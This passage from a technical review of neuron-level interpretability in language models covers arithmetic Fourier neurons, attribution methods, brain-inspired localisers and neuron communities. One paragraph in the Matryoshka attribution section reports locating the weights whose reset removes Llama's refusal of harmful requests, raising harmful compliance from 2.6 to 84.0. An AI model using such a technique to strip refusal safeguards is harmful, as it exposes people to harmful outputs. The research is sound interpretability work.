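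The score uses only the output vector, so a neuron that is never active could pass. The ablations rule this out for the group as a whole. The table gives percent accuracy for questions that add at most one full cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
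| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |

The 28 neurons are necessary for much of the model's accuracy, and they are nearly sufficient within layer 18. Both tests leave all other layers intact. Without the 28 neurons, the model's accuracy is still well above chance, so other parts of the model can do some of the addition.

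### Periodic features

The 28 neurons represent a sum by its position on several circles of different sizes. For a sum n and a circle with period T, the position is

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

These are Fourier features, named after the method of building a function out of waves. The periods in Llama are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The model uses them even for months and hours. The next table shows the angle for three sums on four of the circles.

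| Period | 22 | 23 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | 72° | 108° | 72° |
| 100 | 79° | 83° | 115° |

On the largest circle, 22 and 23 are only about 4 degrees apart, so they are easy to confuse. On the smallest, they are opposite each other. But 22 and 32 are at the same point on each of the three smaller circles, so the model needs long periods for the rough size and short ones for the last digit.

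Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons fall into groups, one for each period. A neuron whose activation rises and falls every five numbers has an output vector that points along the circle with period 5. Each neuron in the group pushes in its own direction on the circle, and the pushes add up to roughly the correct angle.

The gated layer can help because it multiplies two numbers. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about hours, the gate mainly reads one input and the linear part mainly reads the other. Multiplying waves is a way to add angles, as the identity

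cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

shows. One neuron could supply the first product and another the second. The real neurons only approximate this, since the gate also applies a nonlinear function.

Two neurons with period 2 respond to odd and even sums. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, much as 254 no longer ranked above 259 in the earlier example.

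The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with periods of 50 and 100 are almost inactive. The other periods all divide 20, so neurons with those periods can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00, and something else must do so. When only the 28 neurons remain in layer 18, most of the errors that appear come from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

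### Moving a sum from one question to another

If the model computes 14 when it answers "six months after August" with February, that 14 should be usable in another task. Feucht and colleagues tested this by inserting the result from the month question into an ordinary addition. Across such questions, the model then gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. It never answered with a month. For questions the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the right sum (here 30) still appeared in 63% of cases. The addition had often succeeded, and the error came from converting the sum back to a month.

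In the reverse direction, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Over all sums, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself.

They also trained probes to read the circles on ordinary additions, then used the probes' directions to change the answers to the other questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month or hour. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. The method also largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January".

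Weekdays fit the account less well. The sums were consistently off by four, so Feucht and colleagues counted Monday as 5 when they moved sums between tasks. For the probes, they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes it easier to get a good fit. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though the ablations show that the model does use the neurons for weekdays.

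### Whether the two accounts conflict

A neuron that responds to sums with remainder 2 after division by 5 fits both accounts, because it follows one of the rules of Nikankin and colleagues and its response is also a wave with period 5. A wave with period 100 changes so slowly that a neuron following it could appear to respond to a range.

The studies also cover different stages. Feucht and colleagues describe how layer 18 forms the sum but leave open how later layers turn it into an answer. They removed all but 28 neurons from layer 18 and left the later layers intact, including neurons that promote particular numbers, such as neuron 9208 in layer 31. So 28 neurons could be nearly enough to form a sum, while thousands help select the right token.

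Researchers still disagree about how organised the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules and regard Fourier features as only one part of it. In layer 18, however, neurons with the same period have output vectors that combine to point at the right remainder, which would not be expected of unrelated rules. The evidence therefore favours a structured procedure for this step, at least for small sums. Comparing the 28 neurons with the list of rules would show how much the two descriptions overlap.

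Models may also divide arithmetic differently between feed-forward and attention layers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that feed-forward layers mainly estimated the size of the answer, while attention layers worked out its remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. In Llama 3.1, feed-forward neurons handle those remainders. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the earlier study used models fine-tuned on arithmetic.

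### Finding the same neurons with gradients

Training a subspace takes thousands of prompt pairs and a hypothesis about what the model computes. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a simpler score finds the same neurons. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of activation times gradient over arithmetic prompts, then took the 40 neurons with the highest scores. These included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from layer 18 would include, on average, 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons.

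The match is good evidence that both methods find neurons that matter for addition, but 17 of 28 isn't an error rate, because the 28 neurons depend on a threshold chosen by eye and some of the other 23 in the top 40 could matter too. Some of the 11 that the gradient score missed may have long periods, which would leave them nearly inactive on many small sums and give them a low average.

### Learning the scores

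A gradient score estimates each neuron's effect and then assumes that the neurons with the highest scores also work well as a group. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores on the performance of groups directly. (Arora also led the study of agreement circuits in Llama.) All scores start at zero, and each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts with different answers.
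2. Give each component i a weight αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is its score and σ is the logistic function. Choose c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model on the first prompt. Each component outputs αᵢ times its own value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on the second prompt.
4. Change the scores to make the first prompt's answer more likely.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the set for a larger budget always contains the set for a smaller one.

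Earlier methods for learning masks, including the one that Panigrahi and colleagues used for grafting, produce one mask of roughly one size. Most penalize large masks, and researchers have to tune the strength of the penalty. Getting masks of many sizes from two such methods, DBM and Node Pruning, took about 50 times as much compute as one Matryoshka run and still gave worse results. The Matryoshka method is also related to gradient scores. With plain gradient descent, its first step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training can then adjust the scores to account for how the components work together.

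### What the benchmark measures

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The tasks are addition and subtraction, identifying which person in a sentence received an object, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each ranking, the benchmark keeps a share p of the components, gives the rest their values from the paired prompt, and measures faithfulness F, the share of the logit difference that survives. It does this for ten values of p from 0.1% to 100% and computes the area under the curve:

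CPR = Σ ½(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(Fᵢ + Fᵢ₊₁)

The Matryoshka ranking of connections scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. A circuit that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because leaving out components that oppose the right answer makes the logit difference larger than in the intact model. The score of 5.6 therefore shows that the method is very good at finding components to leave out, not that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

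Small circuits also barely affect the measure. Circuits with 10% to 100% of the components account for 90% of the area, and those with 0.1% to 1% account for less than 1%. Arora and colleagues point out both problems and add a second measure, compactness. This is how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the paired one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so the two ranges count equally.

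Arora and colleagues then ranked individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on a larger set of tasks, including the four from Feucht and colleagues and four on subject-verb agreement. Averaged over tasks, the Matryoshka ranking had the highest CPR for every type of component. On compactness, it beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was slightly behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat. Integrated gradients are therefore still a strong and simpler choice for someone who wants a short list of neurons.

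The advantage was clearer in a test on behaviour. Arora and colleagues applied the method to the difference between the weights of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They looked for the 1% of weights that, if reset to their values before tuning, would stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and compared the results with those of a variant of integrated gradients. Resetting the weights selected by the Matryoshka method raised a score for harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, compared with 59.5 for the gradient method. It also preserved more of the model's ability to follow instructions, with a score of 71.7 against 47.5. The model had scored 74.7 before any weights were reset.

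### How far the neurons generalise

The 28 neurons work on questions with different words, answers and cycle lengths. Few sets of neurons in earlier studies were tested across such varied questions. Feucht and colleagues also tried new wordings of the same questions.

| Question | Intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, "Today is …" | 95.2 | 50.0 | 97.6 |
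| Weekday of a deadline | 40.8 | 22.4 | 40.8 |
| Month of a birthday | 50.8 | 34.1 | 51.5 |
| Month of a birth | 18.8 | 13.2 | 27.1 |
| Time of a flight | 39.5 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Military time | 86.3 | 48.4 | 78.8 |

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy in every case. On the flight question, however, removing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it slightly more, so the 28 aren't close to sufficient there. The model also does poorly on several of these questions before any neurons are removed, which leaves less accuracy to explain.

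All these questions require adding small numbers. The ablations don't show whether removing these neurons would also harm subtraction, multiplication or tasks without numbers, so it is unknown how specific the neurons are to addition. Feucht and colleagues also left out questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?", and questions about the distance between two dates.

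The larger neuron sets provide some evidence about other operations. Nikankin and colleagues report an average overlap of 54% between the sets for two operators (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) and conclude that about 45% of each operator's neurons are unique to it. But if the sets are the same size, a 54% overlap means that two operators share about 70% of their neurons, so many of the neurons seem to serve several operations. Arora and colleagues found something similar for larger components. Their rankings transferred well between subtraction, addition and months, and gave high scores to the two attention heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found copying the two numbers. Shilov and colleagues, however, found separate groups of neurons for addition and multiplication.

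There is less evidence from other models. Nikankin and colleagues obtained similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, but Pythia and GPT-J solve only 30% and 23% of additions, so their neurons are weak evidence of how a model adds reliably. All these models also process multi-digit numbers as single tokens, up to about 520 in Pythia and GPT-J and 1,000 in Llama 3. A model that processes one digit at a time could add column by column, as people do on paper, and might need quite different neurons. Feucht and colleagues examined only Llama 3.1 8B, and they caution that the same mechanism may not exist in other models, even though those also have Fourier features.

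## Neurons shared across language, formal, physical and social tasks

Addition and subtraction are similar tasks, and they seem to share many neurons. Researchers have also looked for broader sharing, with one set of neurons for all grammar tasks and another for all tasks about people's feelings. Much of this work takes its groups from neuroscience. In the human brain, largely separate networks respond to language, to demanding problems such as arithmetic and logic, to reasoning about other people's thoughts, and to predicting how objects will behave. People with damage to the language network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic.

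### A localiser from neuroscience

Neuroscientists find these networks with a functional localiser. They record brain activity in two closely matched conditions, only one of which requires the ability being studied, and select the areas that respond more strongly in that condition. To find the language network, for example, they compare responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words.

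AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the magnitude of every coordinate of every layer's output. They compared the two conditions with Welch's t-statistic,

t = (a₁ − a₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where a₁ and a₂ are the coordinate's average magnitudes on sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The 1% of coordinates with the highest t became the model's "language network". In Llama 3 8B this is about 1,310 of 131,072 coordinates, which are representation dimensions rather than neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues later adapted the procedure to compare types of agreement.

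Setting the selected dimensions to zero severely damaged the models' ability to produce language. Llama 3.1 8B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with a random 1% of its dimensions set to zero. With the selected 1% set to zero, it wrote "of An O of An O of". In ten models, removing a selected 0.125% of the dimensions lowered scores on three language benchmarks much more than removing random ones.

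This damage doesn't show that the dimensions are specific to language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few dimensions have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that disturbing them harms everything a model does. They suspect the localiser picks these dimensions because they are large. Size alone can't be the reason, since multiplying all of a dimension's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But if the localiser picks them for any other reason, zeroing them would still cause a general collapse, like the one Qin and colleagues produced by removing a handful of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves note that a model without its language dimensions can't do any task presented in words.

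The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. To find dimensions for demanding problems, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing these dimensions hurt performance most on hard mathematics questions in only three of ten models. To find dimensions for reasoning about other minds, they compared stories about a character's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Only four of ten models had dimensions that mattered more than random ones for questions about what a character believes.

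A weak localiser could produce these failures even in a model with specialised units. It used only ten stories of each kind, and it always selects the top 1% of units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, random variation would give the selected units t-values above about 2.6. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) adds that reasoning about other minds may not be a single ability, and that neuroscientists have also used economic games and stories about moral intent to locate the brain network involved.

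### Formal and functional language tasks

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) divides linguistic competence into two kinds. Formal competence covers the rules and regularities of a language. Functional competence is the use of language to do things in the world, which also requires abilities such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Hanna and colleagues tested whether the two are separate in language models. They used five formal tasks, such as agreement and forming the plural of an invented noun, and five functional tasks, such as naming a capital and remembering which box holds an apple.

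Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. They ranked the connections with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for pairs with one formal and one functional task. By this measure, formal tasks have only slightly more in common with each other than with functional tasks.

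Overlap counts vital and marginal connections equally. Hanna and colleagues therefore also kept one task's circuit, gave everything else its values from the paired input, and measured how much of the performance on another task survived. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on the direction. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks together. Still, a circuit that reaches at least 0.85 on its own task and about 0.11 on another is mostly specific to its own task.

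In the version published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them. Formal tasks do seem to vary, since *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found a shared mechanism for sentences such as "What did she buy?", where the object has moved to the front, but none for words such as "ever", which usually need a negation.

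Circuits made of whole layers are too coarse to show whether tasks share neurons. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, but two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with what they call neurons, but these are coordinates of each component's output. The resulting circuits made up a much larger share of the model than the circuits of connections did.

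### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues compared hidden units in the feed-forward layers across 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. They studied six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Every task consists of minimal pairs. In a physical task, the model must say whether an object floats or sinks, and the object is a hollow rubber duck in one version and an iron chain in the other. In a social task, the model must say how Wei feels after Ali either praises or shames him in front of the class. Han and colleagues used only pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly. They scored each neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and added up its scores over a task's pairs. They then kept the 0.1% of neurons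 that most supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

To test these neurons, they took the set found on one task and ran the model on a second task, replacing the neurons' activations on each prompt with those from the other prompt in its pair. The table shows the overlap between tasks, measured as for the circuits, and the accuracy lost, in percentage points. "Same" and "other" indicate whether the second task is in the same domain as the first.

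| Domain of the neurons | Overlap, same | Overlap, other | Accuracy lost, same | Accuracy lost, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

In all six models, tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, and disabling one task's neurons hurt performance more on other tasks in its domain. When Han and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

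Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the averages because it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks from the same domain. Nine of its 20 tasks are arithmetic, often the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Counting the four domains equally lowers the average loss within a domain from 25.9 points to 19.1, which is still about eight times the 2.4-point loss across domains.

The evidence for neurons shared within a domain is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating neurons from one social task lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating social neurons did. The nine social tasks range from recognising emotions to working out who is whose boss and judging whether an act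 is moral, so they may not depend on one common ability. Their neurons did, however, overlap significantly more with each other than with those of other tasks (p = 0.017).

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 3% between domains looks like almost none, but it is far more than chance would produce. Suppose two sets each contain a random share p of a model's N neurons. They are expected to have p²N neurons in common, and the two sets together contain about 2pN − p²N different neurons. The expected overlap is therefore about

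p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is 0.05%, so the overlap is about 60 times chance between domains and about 260 times chance within domains.

In Qwen2.5 72B, each task's set has about 2,365 neurons. Two random sets of this size would share two or three neurons. The reported overlaps in this model correspond to roughly 160 shared neurons for two tasks from different domains and 590 for two tasks from the same domain. So even within a domain, most of one task's top neurons are typically not among another's.

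Random sets are a weak baseline because the selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. But even if all the sets came from the same tenth of the neurons, the overlap expected by chance would rise only to 0.5%, and the overlap between domains would still be six times higher. The domains have different top neurons, but they also share some neurons.

That common pool grows as the sets get larger. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over all six models, while the accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5 32B and give the four domains equal weight.

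| Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Overlap, other domains | Overlap, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.2 | 29.0 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 16.6 | 43.0 |

With 5% of neurons selected, tasks in other domains lose 16.6 points. This may help explain why Song and colleagues, who also selected 5%, saw so much damage to other tasks in Llama 2. The top 0.1% is the most specialised part of what a task uses, but the task needs many more neurons, since the loss within a domain more than doubles when the selection grows from 0.1% to 5%.

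### What the ablations measure

The size of the losses also depends on the ablation method. Swapping in activations from the other half of a pair removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5 32B, replacing activations with averages or with zero. Each cell gives the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

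| Domain of the neurons | Swapped activations | Averages | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons matter more within their domain by every method, but the losses are much smaller when the replacement values are uninformative. Replacing the physical neurons' values with averages lowers performance on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points. The headline figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how far these neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, which is more than the model loses without them.

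Swapping can also hide a dependence between domains, because it doesn't change what the two prompts share, such as the grammar of the sentences about the duck and the chain. The zeroing results are more informative here, and they support Han and colleagues, because zeroing the language neurons lowered scores in other domains by only 0.7 points.

This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models couldn't do anything without their language dimensions, but the two studies removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates that all parts of a layer write to. Han and colleagues selected neurons that affect the choice between two continuations, such as "stand" and "stands", at the last token. Neurons that process both sentences of a pair in the same way, or that matter only at earlier words, would get no score. The small effect on other domains therefore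 shows that reasoning doesn't need the neurons that determine the verb form, but it may still need those that process the question.

Han and colleagues also give an example in which Qwen2.5 32B writes freely about how heat changes a rubber band. When they set the neurons chosen for language to zero (5% of the model's neurons), it made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they instead set the neurons for physical reasoning to zero, it wrote correct English but got the physics wrong. This fits the accuracy results, though it is a single question.

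### Shared words and prompt formats

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical tasks mention materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these topics could produce the same four groups without doing any of the reasoning.

As a check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time for language but only 3% to 9% of the time for the other domains, usually because it gave the same answer to both. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the groups appear only when a model can do the tasks. They also conclude that shared words can't explain the groups, because GPT-2 represents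 word meanings too.

This comparison is weaker than it seems. GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and had no instruction tuning, so ability is only one of several differences. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a separation between two kinds of grammar often did not hold in smaller models, and suggests that specialisation may grow with scale. A large model may also represent the subject of a text in more detail than GPT-2 does. The difference in effect is also smaller than the order of magnitude Han and colleagues claim, with standardised effect sizes of 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. A better control would compare saved copies of one large model from before and after it learned to reason.

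Han and colleagues tested shared meaning more directly by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. In the table, agreement with the four domains is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The last column shows, in standard deviations, how strongly being in the same domain predicts neuron overlap after a regression controls for prompt similarity.

| Basis of the grouping | Agreement with the four domains | Remaining effect of domain |
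|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence vectors (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B's input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of these measures reproduces the groups as well as the neurons do, so shared vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. But sentence vectors, which capture the meaning of a whole sentence, leave a much smaller effect than the other measures. A better measure of meaning, such as one taken from the large model's own middle layers, might leave even less. The comparison also covers only the prompts, whereas attribution patching depends on the two possible answers as well. These are numbers in most arithmetic tasks and emotion words in several social ones.

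The prompt format could also raise the overlap among physical tasks, and between physical and social tasks, because seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks include two solved examples before the question. Comparing the seven physical tasks that use this format with the two that don't would help separate the effect of format from that of physical reasoning.

Some pairs may not isolate the reasoning. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" Han and colleagues count these tasks as logic, but the method may miss neurons used to infer the conclusion from the premises and instead select neurons that respond to the change in the question.

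### The comparison with the brain

Han and colleagues took the domains from neuroscience, so they could not have chosen them to fit the neuron data. This makes the match more informative than if they had named the four groups after seeing the data. Many of the groupings would be expected without any knowledge of the brain, though, such as sums in digits sharing neurons with sums in words. A more distinctive prediction from brain studies is that computer code belongs with mathematics rather than with language, and the neuron data match it. This may be partly because several code tasks require arithmetic to work out what a program prints. The code tasks that only pick an item from a list would be a cleaner test.

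Comparing language models with brains may also help explain why specialised networks exist. One theory holds that the brain saves energy by keeping only a few neurons active for each task. Training a language model doesn't penalise active neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for this kind of specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. They didn't test this. A test would require comparing equally capable models that differ in how much their tasks share neurons. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so models and brains are less independent of each other than bats and birds, which evolved wings separately.

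Unlike the brain's networks, which occupy different regions, the neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and later layers. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers. Han and colleagues did not compare the neurons with brain recordings. They assigned tasks to brain networks based on earlier studies of each network, and acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. They propose using neuron overlap to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Recording people's brain activity on the same prompts would test such predictions, including for the social tasks, where the evidence from the models is weakest.

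## Neuron groups found without choosing a task first

Studies of neurons for French, addition or social reasoning begin with a category that people have named, but a model trained to predict text may organize its computation differently. Shilov and colleagues therefore started from ordinary text, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together, and then investigated what each group does.

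### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

The researchers took ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from English Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They added about 500,000 prompts of more specific kinds, such as code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by activation times gradient, the same score that recovered most of the known addition neurons in layer 18. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer except the last two, where the scores were less concentrated.

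They then linked pairs of neurons that made these lists on the same prompts. Two neurons that are each on many lists will often share prompts by chance, so they converted each pair's number of shared prompts into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above what chance predicts from how often each neuron is listed. An average neuron is in its layer's top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts. Two average neurons would share about one prompt by chance, and would need to share about ten to reach a z-score of 8, the minimum for a link. Two neurons that are rarely listed can exceed that minimum with a single shared prompt, so Shilov and colleagues also required at least five shared prompts.

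The links form a graph, which they divided into groups with the Leiden algorithm. It searches for the division that maximises

Σ [W − γ × n(n − 1)/2]

where the sum runs over groups, n is the number of neurons in a group, W is the sum of the z-scores on its links, and γ is a constant. A group of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it adds to the total only if its average link is stronger than γ. Suppose three neurons have links of 300, 300 and 100. With γ at 128, keeping all three together gives 700 − 384 = 316, and keeping only a strongly linked pair gives 172. With γ at 256, the three together give −68 and the pair gives 44, so the algorithm splits them.

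Because no single γ suits every mechanism, they used six values from 32 to 1024 and pooled the resulting groups, which they call communities. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were each in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests on new text

To test the communities, they used about ten million further prompts and measured how far an intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities from p to q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

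D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is zero if the intervention doesn't change the probabilities. If the model was certain of one token and the intervention lowers that token's probability to 50%, the divergence is about 0.7. If the probability falls only to 82%, the divergence is about 0.2.

For a community and a set of layers S that contain some of its members, they set neurons in S to zero at the last token and computed

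necessity = D(p ‖ p without the community)

sufficiency = D(p ‖ p with only the community and the always-on neurons)

layer necessity = D(p ‖ p with only the always-on neurons)

A community passes on a prompt if necessity and layer necessity are at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the prediction survives. They tested each community on the prompts where at least one member was in the top five. They also tried many choices of S, and a community only had to pass with one of them.

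### The article "an"

One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". To check the reverse, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. They tested six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14.

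| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged, but removing the community changed the model's continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The predictions that stayed the same without the community were mostly in fixed expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can predict the next word from the phrase.

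Removing the six neurons changed the predictions more than removing nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This may be because some of the other neurons favour words like "crucial" that fit the meaning but start with a consonant, and the six normally outweigh them.

This is a stronger test of generality than most studies of grammar, because the 8,000 prompts come from varied text rather than a template. The behaviour is also unusually easy to define, whereas it is much harder to say which prompts a community that promotes words about football should affect.

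### Why removing one neuron does little

Shilov and colleagues next took 100 prompts on which the "an" community passed and tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing its six members. Throughout, they kept the always-on neurons and set all other neurons in the six layers to zero.

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
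| All except 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| Only 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 | about 0.2 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888, in layer 14, performs most of the group's function when it is the only one of the six left. The other five perform it almost perfectly without neuron 11888, and just two of those five perform it fairly well. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

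A toy calculation shows how neurons in a community can become redundant. Suppose that without the community, words starting with a vowel have a combined probability of 5%, or log-odds of about −3, and that each of its six neurons adds 2 to the log-odds. All six together raise the probability to 99.99%. Five raise it to 99.9%, three to 95%, and one to only 27%. Every neuron adds the same amount to the log-odds, but removing one of the six barely changes the probability because the other five already bring it close to 100%.

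The same effect can make gradient scores misleadingly low. When the probability is already 99.99%, a slightly stronger contribution from one neuron hardly changes it, so each neuron's gradient is close to zero. The method still found this community, perhaps because it ranks neurons within each layer and doesn't require a minimum score, but it could miss communities that are even more redundant.

Not all communities have redundant neurons. In one community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

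### What the groups do

The table gives some of the published examples, with the model's top prediction before and after removing the community.

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Recognise a plural -s | 9 | Finally, some NGOs | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
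| Copy a name (here "Delta.exe") | 7 | should check the | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Multiply and divide | 42 | Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |
| Complete "each other" | 6 | farmers often come together to help | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| Hold back "fraction" | 2 | we could conceivably give | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

The model also uses the multiplication community to convert between kilometres and miles, which tests of written sums alone would have missed. With the community removed, the model still outputs a prime number of about the right size, so other components must supply a rough answer.

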